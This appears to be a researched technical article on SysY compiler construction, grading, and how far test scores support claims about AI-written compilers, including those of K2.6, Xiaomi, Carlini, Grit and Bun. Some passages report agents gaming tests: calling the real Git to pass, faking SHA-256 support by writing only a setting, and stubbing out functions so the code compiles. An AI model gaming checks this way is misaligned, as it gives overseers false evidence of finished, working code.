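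Nested array initialisers are harder. The definition allows a programmer to fill a 3 × 2 array with `{1,2,{3},5}`, which must give the rows 1 2, 3 0 and 5 0. The inner braces stand for a whole row, and zeros fill any empty places. A compiler that removes the inner braces produces 1 2, 3 5 and 0 0. With more dimensions, how much a brace covers depends on its position. In a 2 × 3 × 4 array, a brace after four plain numbers covers a row of four, but a brace after twelve covers a block of twelve.

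A method for initialising local arrays may also fail for global ones. In *Lab6 Global Variables and If else* (谭), a student reports initialising arrays with a series of store instructions, which worked for local arrays. Global arrays are defined outside any function, so there was nowhere to put the instructions. The student had to build the whole array as a constant, and then rewrote the local case in a similar way.

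Scoping errors arise when two variables share a name. Peking University's IR lecture gives an example in which a loop uses a variable `n` to count down from ten, while an inner block declares another `n` for temporary results. If the compiler keeps only one entry per name, the temporary results overwrite the counter and the loop runs far more than ten times. To prevent this, the compiler keeps a stack of symbol tables. It adds an empty table at each opening brace, removes it at the closing brace, and looks up names from the newest table to the oldest.

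The two arrays named `q` in the example need different treatment as well. In `main`, the stack frame contains the array itself. In `cost`, it contains only the array's address, which the program must load before it can reach an element. A compiler that confuses the two cases reads unrelated data from the frame of `cost`. For an array parameter with two dimensions, such as `int a[][3]`, the element `a[i][j]` is at

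address of a + i × 12 + j × 4

because a row of three integers takes 12 bytes. The number of rows does not appear in the formula, which is why the programmer can leave out the first length but no other.

A compiler can get function calls wrong when they have many arguments or are nested. RISC-V has eight registers for integer arguments, `a0` to `a7`. A ninth argument goes on the stack, and the called function finds it by adding the size of its own frame to the stack pointer. If that frame is 48 bytes, the ninth argument is at `48(sp)`. In a nested call such as `cost(q, cost(q, 1, 1), 2)`, if the compiler puts the address of `q` in `a0` for the outer call before making the inner call, the inner call overwrites it with its result.

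Large local arrays can exceed a limit on the numbers that processor instructions can hold. The number in `addi sp, sp, -16` has 12 bits, so it must be between −2,048 and 2,047. A local array of 1,000 integers needs 4,000 bytes, but `addi sp, sp, -4000` is not a valid instruction. The same limit applies to the offsets from `sp` in loads and stores. LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler framework, splits moderately large adjustments in two on LoongArch, a processor design with the same 12-bit limit. For this array, it would subtract 2,048 and then 1,952. The assembler rejects the invalid instruction, so the error is easy to notice once someone compiles a program with a large local array.

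Converting a `float` to an `int` must drop the fraction, so 4.9 becomes 4. The RISC-V instruction for this, `fcvt.w.s`, normally rounds to the nearest integer and gives 5 unless the compiler adds the option `rtz` (round towards zero). A test that converts 4.0 would pass either way. Under the SysY definition, converting an `int` to a `float` keeps the value the same, but a 32-bit `float` has only 24 bits of precision and cannot represent every `int` exactly. For example, 16,777,217 becomes 16,777,216.

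Most of these mistakes don't affect ordinary programs, so a compiler can pass much of a test suite and still have several of them.

### From correct code to fast code

A compiler is correct if the program it produces gives the same results as the source code for every input. An optimising compiler must preserve those results while making the program faster, smaller or better in some other way. The store-everything method is enough for correctness. For `cost`, it produces 43 instructions. The processor executes 33 of them in each round of the loop, and 24 of those 33 read or write memory.

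The biggest improvement comes from register allocation, which keeps values in registers for as long as the program needs them. A value is live at a point in the program if a later instruction may use it. Two values can share a register if neither is live when the program computes the other.

The IR of `cost` has twelve named values. At most seven are live at once, right after the function adds `price` and `tax`: the address of `q`, `price`, `tax`, `i`, `sum`, the quantity `%n` and the new value `%unit`. Seven registers are therefore enough for the function. For example, `%i2` can reuse the register of `%i`, because the old counter isn't used again once `%i2` is computed. With register allocation, each loop iteration takes 10 instructions instead of 33, and only the load of `q[i]` still accesses memory.

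For longer functions, the compiler needs a systematic way to assign registers. Peking University's lecture on code generation presents one method, in which the compiler builds a graph with a point for each value and a line between any two values that cannot share a register. The compiler then colours the points so that connected ones differ, using one colour for each register.

Finding out whether a given number of colours is enough can take impractically long, so compilers use a shortcut. With m registers, the compiler finds a point with fewer than m neighbours, sets it aside and repeats this with the rest. It then puts the points back in reverse order and colours them. Each has at most m − 1 coloured neighbours when it returns, so a colour is always free. If every remaining point has m or more neighbours, the compiler may have to spill a value, which means keeping it in memory and loading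 it when needed.

The choice of which value to spill matters because any store or load added inside a loop runs every round. The compiler usually doesn't know how many rounds a loop will run, so it may assume ten. If `cost` had only six registers, it would then be better to spill `price` than `i`. Spilling `price` would take one store and ten loads, while spilling `i` would take 11 stores and about 30 loads, because the program changes `i` every round and uses it in three places.

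A further optimisation makes the spill unnecessary. Neither `price` nor `tax` changes during the loop, yet the program adds them again in every round. Loop-invariant code motion moves such a calculation in front of the loop. Koopa IR makes this case easy to recognise, because both values come from outside the loop and can have no other definition. Together with register allocation, this gives the following code for `cost`:

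```
cost:
  add  a1, a1, a2      # price + tax, computed once
  li   t0, 0           # i
  li   t1, 0           # sum
test:
  slti t2, t0, 3       # is i < 3?
  beqz t2, end
  slli t2, t0, 2       # i × 4 bytes
  add  t2, a0, t2
  lw   t2, 0(t2)       # q[i]
  mul  t2, t2, a1
  add  t1, t1, t2
  addi t0, t0, 1
  j    test
end:
  mv   a0, t1
  ret
```

A round now takes nine instructions. The function also needs fewer registers, because `price` and `tax` are no longer live once the program has added them, and at most five values are live at a time. But if the loop also used `price` for something else, moving the addition could increase the number of registers needed.

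Sometimes reordering instructions is enough to make a program faster. In Peking University's opening lecture, starting the loads earlier cuts a sequence of nine instructions from 20 processor cycles to 13, because the processor can do other work while it waits for memory. The example program's inputs are all fixed, so an aggressive compiler could go much further, working out the answer itself and reducing `main` to an instruction that returns 77.

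Each added optimisation can break a program that worked. *NUDT SysY Compiler for CSC-2024* (xinchen-jzx) reports that a contest team's compiler passed all the functional test samples, but that the team fixed bugs in dependence analysis and elsewhere after the contest. Compilers use dependence analysis to check whether one round of a loop relies on another, which helps them decide whether several processor cores can share the rounds. In `cost`, every round adds to the same `sum`. If the compiler overlooked that and ran the rounds in parallel, some of the additions could get lost.

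### How the contest and the courses measure the work

The contest gives separate results for correctness and speed. Chen writes in *Encouraging Compiler Optimization Practice for Undergraduate Students through Competition* that the contest's designers wanted universities to teach more than parsing, because undergraduate courses rarely covered code generation and optimisation. In 2020, teams of up to four students had nine weeks to write a compiler for the Raspberry Pi 4B, a small computer with an ARM processor. Of the 72 teams, 21 passed all the functional tests.

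The speed results compare the teams' compilers with gcc. With the setting `-O0`, gcc hardly optimises at all, while with `-O2` and `-O3` it optimises much more. Chen reports that 12 of the 21 successful teams clearly beat `-O0`, and that the top three also beat `-O2` on the ten performance tests. In INSC's *A Brief Analysis of Software Analysis Implementation in Compiler Optimizations*, a later contest team claims to have beaten even `-O3` on the test set. The results are impressive for students, but they cover a small set of programs in a simple language. gcc has to handle all of C, and its developers do not tune it for those tests.

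Rules from a related event show one way to combine the two scores. Beijing Normal University (北京师范大学, 2025) held a campus round for another track of the same national competition, in which students sped up a program that runs a language model. The functional score was the share of tests passed. Speed counted only for teams that passed at least 80% of the tests. The fastest team got 100 points for speed, and a team half as fast would get 50. In its README, the NUDT team likewise compares its performance in the 2024 compiler final with the best result.

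University courses put more weight on correctness. At Peking University, the automatic tests check only whether the compiler's assembly code works, according to csdiy.wiki. A student's notes on another course, *Compiler Implementation*, list five labs that lead from SysY to RISC-V and make up 25% of the grade. Tests and an acceptance check decide 90% of the lab mark, and written reports decide the rest. Optimisation earns only a bonus. Labs and quizzes make up 35% of the grade, and the bonus cannot raise their total above that, so it can only make up for marks lost on them.

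Some courses also mark each stage separately. Beihang University's approach, described in *一种支持编译器构造全过程分阶段自动评判的实验教学案例*, requires students to submit machine-checkable output after every stage from lexical analysis to code generation, and ends with a speed ranking. A student whose parser is wrong finds out before building on it. Tests that only run the finished program don't show which stage caused a failure.

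Universities also differ in how much help they give students. Peking University's practice course takes 60 class hours, and students write in C, C++ or Rust without any starting code. Many struggled to build a compiler from nothing, so in 2022 a teaching assistant, MaxXing, introduced Koopa IR and a guide that divides the project into nine steps. In the university's advanced course of spring 2025, the project was worth 40% of the grade, and the lecturers warned students about the heavy workload. Xiaomi later used the Peking University project to demonstrate one of its models. In 2025, Tsinghua University gave its students a code framework, which yikechayedan published in *thss-2025-compiler-final*. The framework uses ANTLR, which generates the lexical analyser and parser from a grammar.

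Contest entries tend to be much larger than the assignment requires. The compiler that its makers measured against `-O3` has about 15,000 lines of Rust. The NUDT team worked on its 2024 entry from February to August and ended up with more than 50,000 lines, over 30,000 of them written by hand. *A SysY Compiler*, by Huang, Xiong and colleagues, describes how another NUDT team of four divided up the work on its 2022 entry. One member wrote the front end and the middle of the compiler, another handled instruction selection and low-level optimisations, and the other two worked on register allocation. One of them also wrote the test scripts.

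Many of these compilers are public, including the NUDT entries. Readers of the Koopa manual can also find links to two complete SysY compilers, one in Rust and one in C++, on docs.rs, which hosts documentation for Rust software. Anyone attempting the task today can therefore consult finished compilers as well as textbooks.

How long a contest entry takes depends on how far a team pushes its optimisations. The 2022 contest ran from March to 22 August, with a preliminary round, an online final and an oral defence, according to Nankai University's *NKU Shines at Compiling System Design Competition* (2022). In the 2020 contest, teams of up to four people had nine weeks, which is close to Moonshot's estimate that its compiler equalled two months of work by four engineers.

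## The SysY compiler run and what 140 passed tests show

Moonshot claims that K2.6 built a full SysY compiler from scratch in 10 hours and passed all 140 functional tests without human intervention. It estimates that the same work would take a team of four engineers two months. VentureBeat's article, *Kimi K2.6 runs agents for days*, has no further detail on the run, and several terms in the claim are ambiguous.

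"From scratch" may mean that the agent started with an empty folder and wrote everything itself, or only that it didn't start from an existing SysY compiler. Some projects under GitHub's *sysy* tag build on existing tools. Students at Nankai University use bison and yacc, programs that generate a parser from a grammar. Another project, Sysyc, translates SysY into the IR of QBE, an existing back end that allocates registers and produces assembly. An agent that did the same could skip most of the back-end work. "Full" suggests that K2.6's compiler covers the whole path from source code to assembly, but the agent may not have written every part of it.

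"Without human intervention" describes only the run itself. Before it starts, an engineer could spend days writing a detailed design for the agent to follow, and then nobody would have to intervene during the run.

### What Moonshot left out

Anyone who wants to judge or repeat the run would need the information in the table below, none of which Moonshot AI seems to have published. The company's July 2026 post, *Kimi K3*, presents a different compiler, which a later model wrote for graphics processors.

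| Missing detail | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Prompt and starting files | Whether the agent began with a design, a code framework or neither |
| Harness and internet access | Whether the agent could look up or download an existing SysY compiler |
| One agent or several | How much work the 10 hours contain |
| Number of attempts | Whether the result is typical or the best of many |
| Implementation language | Which existing libraries and tools could help |
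| Target processor | How hard the back end was, and what others need to run the output |
| Tool calls and cost | How the run compares with the other two, and with paying engineers |
| Speed scores | Whether the compiler optimises at all |
| Source code | Whether outsiders can check any of this |
| The tests, and whether the agent could see them | What a perfect score implies about other programs |

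At the pace of the other two runs, 10 hours would allow for about 770 to 3,300 tool calls. At the price Nguyen and colleagues paid for their 400-step sessions with the later model K2.7, those calls would cost very roughly $15 to $70. Several agents working in parallel would cost more.

It is unclear which test suite Moonshot used. The national contest is the obvious candidate because it has its own functional tests, but Chen does not say how many, and no published source seems to connect a suite of 140 tests with Moonshot's run. Moonshot also did not say whether the tests were hidden. Xiaomi did specify this when it reported its own model's result on Peking University's compiler project.

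### What a perfect score can prove

Suppose first that the agent never saw the tests, and that someone drew them at random from the kind of programs the compiler is meant for. Let p be the share of such programs that the compiler gets wrong. It passes a single test with probability 1 − p and all 140 with probability (1 − p)¹⁴⁰, which gives:

| Share of programs the compiler gets wrong | Chance of passing all 140 tests |
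|---|---|
| 0.1% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 50% |
| 1% | 24% |
| 2.1% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.08% |

By a common convention, statisticians reject a value of p if the observed result would have had less than a 5% chance under it. The highest value that survives is the solution of

0.05 = (1 − p)¹⁴⁰

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/140) ≈ 0.021

Under these assumptions, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 2.1%. Most programmers would consider a compiler broken if it got one program in 200 wrong, yet such a compiler would have about an even chance of passing all 140 tests. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

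Test suites aren't random samples, so the compiler's true failure rate on ordinary code could be higher or lower than the bound suggests. Test authors usually try to cover each feature, including the awkward ones, so a suite may contain more difficult cases than 140 everyday programs would, and the compiler could fail less often on ordinary code. But a suite can also miss a mistake entirely, such as rounding 4.9 up to 5 in a conversion that should drop the fraction.

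Similar tests also provide less information. If the 140 tests were 35 groups of four near-identical programs, the compiler would pass or fail each group as a whole. The effective sample size would then be 35, and the upper bound would be 8.2%.

The bound also depends on the number of attempts. If Moonshot had the model build ten compilers, all with the same failure rate, and reported one that passed every test, the bound would rise from 2.1% to 3.7%, because at least one of ten compilers is more likely to pass every test by chance than a single compiler is.

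Another limitation of functional tests is that they use only valid programs, so they don't show whether a compiler rejects invalid ones. A compiler that accepted `cost(q)` when `cost` needs three arguments could still pass all 140 tests. Other test suites check this separately. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) lists an internal set of 106 cases for a C compiler written by AI agents, 20 of which are programs that the compiler must reject.

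### If the agent could see the tests

If the agent could run the 140 tests while it worked, the score doesn't put an upper bound on the compiler's error rate on other programs. The agent would keep fixing failures and rerunning the suite until every test passed. A successful run would therefore end at 140 out of 140 whether the compiler got 0.1% or 20% of other programs wrong.

Reaching that point would still be an achievement, since most student teams in the 2020 contest did not get that far. An agent that finds and fixes faults for ten hours without breaking what already works has done something useful, even if it could see the tests. But its score would no longer measure how well the compiler handles programs outside the suite.

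The risk is overfitting, in which a program fits its tests better than the task they represent. A compiler could do this crudely by recognising the test programs and outputting stored answers, but overfitting can also happen without any intent to cheat. Suppose a test fails because it declares a local array of 1,000 integers, and a single `addi` instruction can't lower the stack pointer far enough to make room for it. The agent makes the compiler split every large adjustment into two instructions, and the test passes. But two such instructions can lower the stack pointer by at most 4,096 bytes, so an array of 2,000 integers still fails. The general solution is to put the size in a register and subtract that, but the agent has no reason to look for it if no test has a larger array.

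In McGill University's *Test report* (2026), a student compiler for a language other than SysY passed 32 of 33 ordinary tests for code generation but only 10 of 14 hidden ones. If both sets were equally hard, there would be only about a 2% chance of at least four of the five failures landing among the hidden tests. The hidden tests may have been harder, though. The gap was small in the earlier stages, lexical analysis and parsing, where the compiler passed 87 of 88 ordinary tests and 22 of 23 hidden ones.

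*SysLLMatic* (2025), a study of using language models to speed up existing software, also provides some evidence on AI-written changes that pass their tests. A manual review of the programs that had passed found that one of 145 short programs from the benchmark HumanEval had lost its core function. The optimised version of a larger program, the Java code analyser PMD, gave wrong output for two of 601 files. Both rates are below 1%, so passing tests was usually a good sign, but the tests had missed a fault as basic as a missing function.

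### SysY compilers in the training data

Hiding the tests during the run would not help much if the model had already seen them in training. SysY compilers had been public for more than five years when K2.6 came out. Ecosyste.ms' *Awesome*, an index of open-source projects, dates the repository of *ARMv7a上的SysY编译器* to August 2020, and the copyright notice on the USTB NSCSCC team's compiler ends in the same year. GitHub listed nine C++ projects under the "sysy" tag in November 2024. The total number of public SysY compilers is certainly higher, because tagging is voluntary and many students write in other languages.

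Some of the course's tests are also public. *SysY Compiler*, a student project from Peking University, links to test cases that the course released, which are only part of the tests on the course's own machine. The course staff also maintain 22 public repositories, according to the university's *PKU Compiler Course*.

Nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much of this was in K2.6's training data. But according to Kili Technology, code was one of four kinds of material in the 15.5 trillion tokens that Moonshot used to train the underlying K2 model. That code very likely included at least one SysY compiler.

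K2.6 probably didn't recite a SysY compiler from memory, since that would hardly have taken 10 hours. More likely, it already knew from public sources which stages to build, which IR designs suit the language and which mistakes to expect. Engineers would consult the same sources, so the advantage isn't unfair. But building a SysY compiler, though a large job, is well documented, so success at it is weak evidence that an agent could design a system with few precedents.

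Since K2.6's weights are open, an outsider could test how much familiarity with SysY helps the model. They could invent a variant of SysY with an unusual loop statement and different rules for array initialisers, then ask the model to write a compiler for each version. If it did much worse on the variant, that would suggest it relies heavily on memory.

### Four engineers for two months

Four engineers each working 160 hours a month would work 1,280 hours in two months, or 128 hours for each hour of the run. VentureBeat's article does not give the basis for Moonshot's estimate. It could come from engineers who had built such a compiler, or from the 2020 contest, which had a similar team size and schedule, though nothing confirms a link to the contest.

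If Moonshot did have the contest in mind, 1,280 hours is probably too many. Students have other courses, and they spend much of their time learning how a compiler works. Four students working 15 hours a week for nine weeks would put in 540 hours, which lowers the ratio to 54. The ratio is only 6 if we use the 60 class hours of Peking University's practice course, although homework probably adds to those hours. An experienced compiler engineer might need a week or two for a plain SysY compiler.

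The estimate of four engineers for two months could also be too low if K2.6's compiler produced code that ran as fast as code from the NUDT team's 2024 contest entry, which took about half a year to build.

The functional tests can't settle this, because a compiler can pass them without optimising much. *SysY Compiler* passed all its tests, although it calls its register allocation "naive" and mentions heavy use of loads and stores. Until Moonshot publishes speed scores, K2.6's compiler could be anything from a good course project to a strong contest entry.

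The comparison also sets hours of labour against elapsed time. If one agent did the job, 10 hours is a fair measure of its working time. But if Moonshot used a swarm, even ten sub-agents working throughout would amount to 100 agent-hours. The difference matters a great deal for judging how efficiently the model works, though hardly at all to a company that just needs a compiler quickly.

### Stronger ways to check a compiler

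The simplest improvement is to test the compiler on programs that the agent couldn't see. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) does this in one of its tasks, which asks an agent to write a C compiler in Rust. The agent can use more than 780 visible tests. After it finishes, the benchmark adds a hidden suite, for a total of roughly 900 programs, and the compiler passes only if its behaviour matches gcc's on every one. The agent may use gcc to assemble and link the compiler's output but not to compile C, so the benchmark also checks that the submission isn't a wrapper around gcc or a table of stored answers.

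A fixed hidden test suite loses its value once it leaks. Random differential testing avoids this by generating new programs. A tester compiles each program with both the new compiler and an established one, runs both executables on the same input and investigates any difference. Nobody has to write expected outputs, so running thousands of tests takes little more than computer time. *SysY 语言定义(2022 版)* explains that SysY is based on a subset of C, so gcc could serve as the reference compiler. The tester would have to supply the runtime library and a generator that uses only SysY's features.

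*Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* reports a small test of this kind, using its AI-written compiler on 100 programs from Csmith, a generator of random C programs. The compiler passed 93. The other seven timed out under both compilers, so they don't show whether the AI-written one compiled them correctly. By the same calculation as before, 93 passes with no failures put an upper bound of about 3.2% on the failure rate, provided that the agents had not already debugged the compiler on those programs. The bound applies only to programs like those Csmith generates, which may differ from the ones people write.

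The programs must also have only one correct result. If a program reads `q[3]` from an array of three elements, C leaves the behaviour undefined, and two correct compilers may produce different output. In *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing*, Ni and Li (2025) address this problem in test code written by a language model. They first discard functions that don't compile, often because the model ran out of space before finishing them. They then run the rest on generated inputs and discard any input that causes an error, such as an index beyond the end of an array. Peking University has a public repository called "sysY-UB-checker". "UB" presumably stands for undefined behaviour, so a similar tool may already exist for SysY.

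Ni and Li also found that their functions did not expose compiler bugs when tested one at a time, so their method combines them into larger programs. Compiler faults often depend on a combination of features, such as a nested call inside a loop that has already used up the registers. Short functional tests that each cover one feature could miss many of these faults. A newly written compiler will also have simpler bugs, so short tests are still a sensible place to start.

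Differential testing finds wrong results but doesn't measure speed. To measure speed, Moonshot could follow the contest and publish running times on a named processor, next to those of gcc at `-O0` and `-O2`. The agent should again not have tuned for the test programs. Every optimised program would also have to pass a correctness check, since a program that skips part of its work can run very fast.

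Unlike any number of tests, a proof can cover every possible program. For a compiler, the proof must show that whenever the compiler accepts a program with defined behaviour, the assembly it produces behaves as the source code requires. This takes exact mathematical definitions of SysY and the processor's instructions. A proof checker, a small program that accepts only valid logical steps, then checks the proof. Anyone who trusts the checker and the definitions does not need to trust whoever wrote the compiler or the proof, which is a great advantage when both may come from an AI model.

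Tests are still useful before a proof. *HELIX* (2026), on a verified compiler for control systems, describes twelve tests that its developers ran before attempting one. Together the tests covered every operator of the compiler's input language, and each used random floating-point numbers as data. Twelve tests would be weak evidence on their own, but these only had to catch obvious errors before the much harder work of proving the compiler correct.

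Formal verification has long taken too much work for most software. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. AI models are now reducing that work. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), the AI company Anthropic described a project in which its model Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. For some libraries, Claude first had to fix bugs that prevented the proofs.

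Those properties are narrower than compiler correctness. One proof, for a RISC-V library, rules out crashes from memory errors in single-threaded test programs, for inputs up to a certain size. A compiler could meet that standard and still turn 4.9 into 5. Proving that it translates every program correctly is harder, though SysY, with 31 grammar rules, is a much smaller language than C. Moonshot has not reported attempting such a proof for K2.6's compiler.

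## Other compilers and large programs written by AI agents

Within days of K2.6's release, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi reported almost the same result from its own model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which also wrote a SysY compiler. Xiaomi gave more detail than Moonshot did. Engineers at Anthropic, GitHub and elsewhere have since described much larger projects, including what the people involved had to do.

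### Xiaomi's SysY compiler

MiMo-V2.5-Pro is an open-weight model about the size of K2.6, with 1.02 trillion parameters, 42 billion of them active for each token. Its context window of one million tokens is about four times as long as K2.6's. According to Xiaomi, the model completed Peking University's compiler course project in 4.3 hours, using 672 tool calls. It wrote the compiler in Rust, and the compiler passed all 233 tests in the course's hidden suite.

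The suite has 110 tests of the Koopa IR, 103 of the RISC-V assembly and 20 of performance. The first version that compiled passed 137 tests, or 59%. At least 27 of those were outside the IR group, so the agent must have been able to compile at least simple programs from source code to assembly before it started on the details. It then completed the IR tests, the RISC-V tests and finally the performance tests.

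At turn 512 the agent reorganised some code and broke two RISC-V tests in a group labelled "lv9", presumably the last of the nine steps in the university's project guide. It found the cause, fixed the failures and carried on. Moonshot has published nothing comparable about its compiler, though this is only one incident that Xiaomi chose to report.

The meaning of "hidden" during the run is less clear, because the agent somehow learned that two tests had started to fail. It may have used the course's public test cases, while Xiaomi separately scored each version on the full suite. If so, 233 passes would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1.3%, by the same calculation as for Moonshot's 140. But the bound doesn't hold if the agent could see its score on the hidden suite while it worked.

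A later description doesn't settle this. Zhang writes in *From Thinking to Doing*, the abstract of a talk for Xiaomi at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, that the compiler passed all tests "on first submission". The first version that compiled failed 96 tests, so it can't be the submission Zhang means. Zhang may mean that the agent handed in the finished compiler only once.

Nobody can rank a score of 233 out of 233 in 4.3 hours against 140 out of 140 in 10 hours without knowing more about the tests and the settings. Both compilers passed every test, so the scores don't show how much harder a suite each could have passed. Xiaomi's 233 tests may include many programs twice, once for the IR and once for the assembly, which would leave only about 130 different programs. The language may also differ, because the course apparently leaves out floating-point numbers.

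The durations are also hard to compare because they depend on how fast the servers generated text, how long each agent spent on optimisation and whether several agents worked at once. Neither Xiaomi nor Moonshot has said which harness it used for its compiler or how many attempts it made. Both models have open weights, so an outsider could run each one several times on the same task, with the same harness and hidden tests.

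Xiaomi compares its run with several weeks of work by one student, while Moonshot compares its own with two months of work by four engineers. For a plain SysY compiler, Xiaomi's estimate seems more realistic.

### Anthropic's C compiler

Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had already taken on a more ambitious compiler in February 2026. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how his 16 agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a C compiler over two weeks. They read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million in almost 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of Rust, about twice the length of the NUDT team's 2024 contest entry.

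Carlini also gives the conditions missing from Moonshot's claim. The agents started from scratch, had no internet access and could use only Rust's standard library. He asked for a gcc-compatible optimising compiler that could build the Linux kernel. He specified an IR in static single assignment form but left most of the design to the agents.

The harness was simple. Whenever a session ended, a loop started a new one with an empty context window, so the agents had to keep notes on their progress in files. On average, an agent read a million tokens and wrote 70,000 per session. No agent was in charge of the others. Each worked on its own copy of the code, claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder, and merged its changes with the other agents' when it finished.

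Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build real open-source programs, and added new tests when he noticed mistakes. To save context space, the tests printed only a few lines and put the details in a log file. Left alone, the agents would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran a sample of 1% or 10%. Each agent had its own sample, which stayed the same between runs so that it was easy to notice when something broke.

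The Linux kernel needed another approach because compiling it is one huge task, whereas in a test suite each agent can work on a different failing test. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini solved this by using gcc as a reference. His test program compiled most of the kernel's files with gcc and the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the problem was not in the files compiled with the new compiler. If it failed, the program could compile some of those files with gcc instead and try again. For example, halving the selection each time finds one faulty file among 64 in six steps.

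This let the agents fix different bugs in different files. Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

By the end, the compiler could build Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It could also compile the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis, and the game Doom. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including gcc's "torture tests". The agents had worked on many of these tests and programs, so the results don't show how often the compiler fails on unfamiliar code. The source code is public, so anyone can test the compiler on other programs.

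Carlini acknowledges that the compiler still relies on gcc for some steps. An x86 computer starts Linux in an old 16-bit mode, for which Linux allows only 32 kilobytes of code. The new compiler's version took more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls gcc for this part. The new compiler's own assembler and linker, which turn assembly into a finished program, still had bugs, and Carlini used gcc's for his demonstration.

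The programs it produces are also less efficient than those gcc produces with all optimisations off. In the 2020 SysY contest, 12 student teams clearly beat gcc at that setting, but they were compiling a much simpler language and competing on speed.

Carlini tried hard to remove these limitations, but new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Much of the difference between the two models would not have shown up in test scores alone. Few real programs are written in SysY, so K2.6's compiler is harder to test on them.

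### Why C is harder than SysY

SysY leaves out most of what makes C difficult to compile. For example, the line `a * b;` is always a multiplication in SysY. In C, if an earlier line defined `a` as a type, the same line declares `b` as a pointer, a variable that holds a memory address. A C parser therefore has to check the symbol table to determine which syntax tree to build.

C also has many more types than SysY, which converts only between `int` and `float`, and C's conversion rules surprise even experienced programmers. In the comparison `-1 < 1u`, the `u` marks an unsigned integer, which cannot be negative. C converts −1 to an unsigned integer too, producing 4,294,967,295, so the comparison is false.

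Compilers must also lay out structures, which group several values together, in the same way if their code is to share data. A one-byte character followed by a four-byte integer normally takes up eight bytes, because the compiler leaves three bytes empty so that the integer starts at an address that is a multiple of four. If two compilers leave different gaps, code compiled by one will misread data from the other. Carlini's method for the kernel combined files compiled by gcc with files compiled by his agents' compiler, so the agents' compiler had to match gcc in all these details. A SysY program is a single file, and its compiler only has to work with a small runtime library.

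Linux also relies on gcc's extensions to standard C. Meeting all these demands took more work. If all 16 agents worked around the clock for two weeks, they put in about 5,400 agent-hours, compared with 10 for K2.6's run if Moonshot used a single agent.

### Critics and defenders of the C compiler

Much of the argument over Carlini's project concerned how much credit the agents deserved. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) quotes a critic who pointed out that a human engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and find a way forward when all 16 agents got stuck. Carlini's own account supports this. The agents wrote the code without him, but they would not have gotten the kernel to compile without his idea of mixing in gcc's output.

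Other critics objected that the model had been trained on the kind of code it was asked to write. Denying it internet access doesn't resolve this objection, because its training data almost certainly included public C compilers, just as K2.6's very likely included SysY compilers.

Some supporters compared the agents' two weeks with the 37 years humans have worked on gcc. Steve Sinofsky, also quoted by InfoQ, replied that gcc fully supported C as it existed in 1987. Later work added support for new versions of the language and new processors, and improved optimisation.

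The most useful review came from Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM. In a passage from *The Claude C Compiler* reproduced on the discussion site Tildes, Lattner (2026) called the project a milestone because the AI had kept a whole engineering system coherent through many rounds of tests and failures. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, quotes Lattner's view that the compiler resembles "a competent textbook implementation", something a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project.

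Lattner also found design choices that seemed meant to pass tests rather than handle the general case. He could check for such overfitting because the code is public.

### Git's tests without Git's code

Carlini's project inspired Scott Chacon, a co-founder of GitHub, to try the same approach on Git, the version-control system. *Grit* describes the result, a new version of Git in Rust that agents wrote between April and June 2026. Chacon told the agents to make Git's own test suite pass. Their version, also called Grit, has over 360,000 lines and passes 41,715 of 42,001 tests, or 99.3%. Chacon deliberately skipped some parts of the suite, such as those for email.

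Passing the tests did not reliably show that a feature worked. Some agents passed them by calling the original Git, until Chacon changed the instructions to forbid it. The agents also passed tests of SHA-256, a newer method that Git can use to identify files, without implementing it. Those tests only checked that Git recorded the chosen method in its settings, and none involved saving a file. Grit wrote "sha256" in the settings but kept using the old method.

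In mid-April one agent broke the test program. The pass rate appeared to collapse, and Chacon nearly abandoned the project. When he returned to it in June, another agent found the mistake and the rate went back up to about 80%. An unattended agent that trusted the false results could have spent days repairing code that already worked.

Despite Grit's 99.3% score, Chacon warns that nobody has yet used it for real work and that it may corrupt data. This is a much more cautious interpretation of a near-perfect score than appears in either SysY announcement, even though Chacon had 300 times as many tests as Moonshot.

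### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Bun is a popular tool for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, where programmers have to release memory themselves. Bun had many bugs in which it released memory twice, too early or not at all. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes, so Sumner decided to port Bun to Rust, which means translating the code while keeping its behaviour the same.

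*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents ported Bun's 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments, in 11 days in May 2026. Up to 64 agents worked at once, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The job cost about $165,000 at list prices, even though 92% of the text the model read came from the cheaper cache. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral judge of its model.

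He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how Zig's patterns should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other agents recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. One agent wrote each new file, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the first agent's reasoning, so they were less likely to repeat its mistakes.

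At first none of the new code worked. Rust's compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the harness divided among the agents. Some agents replaced faulty functions with empty ones that compiled but did nothing, so Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions to stop this. For most of the 11 days he watched the agents' output and corrected the process when it went wrong, instead of fixing the code by hand.

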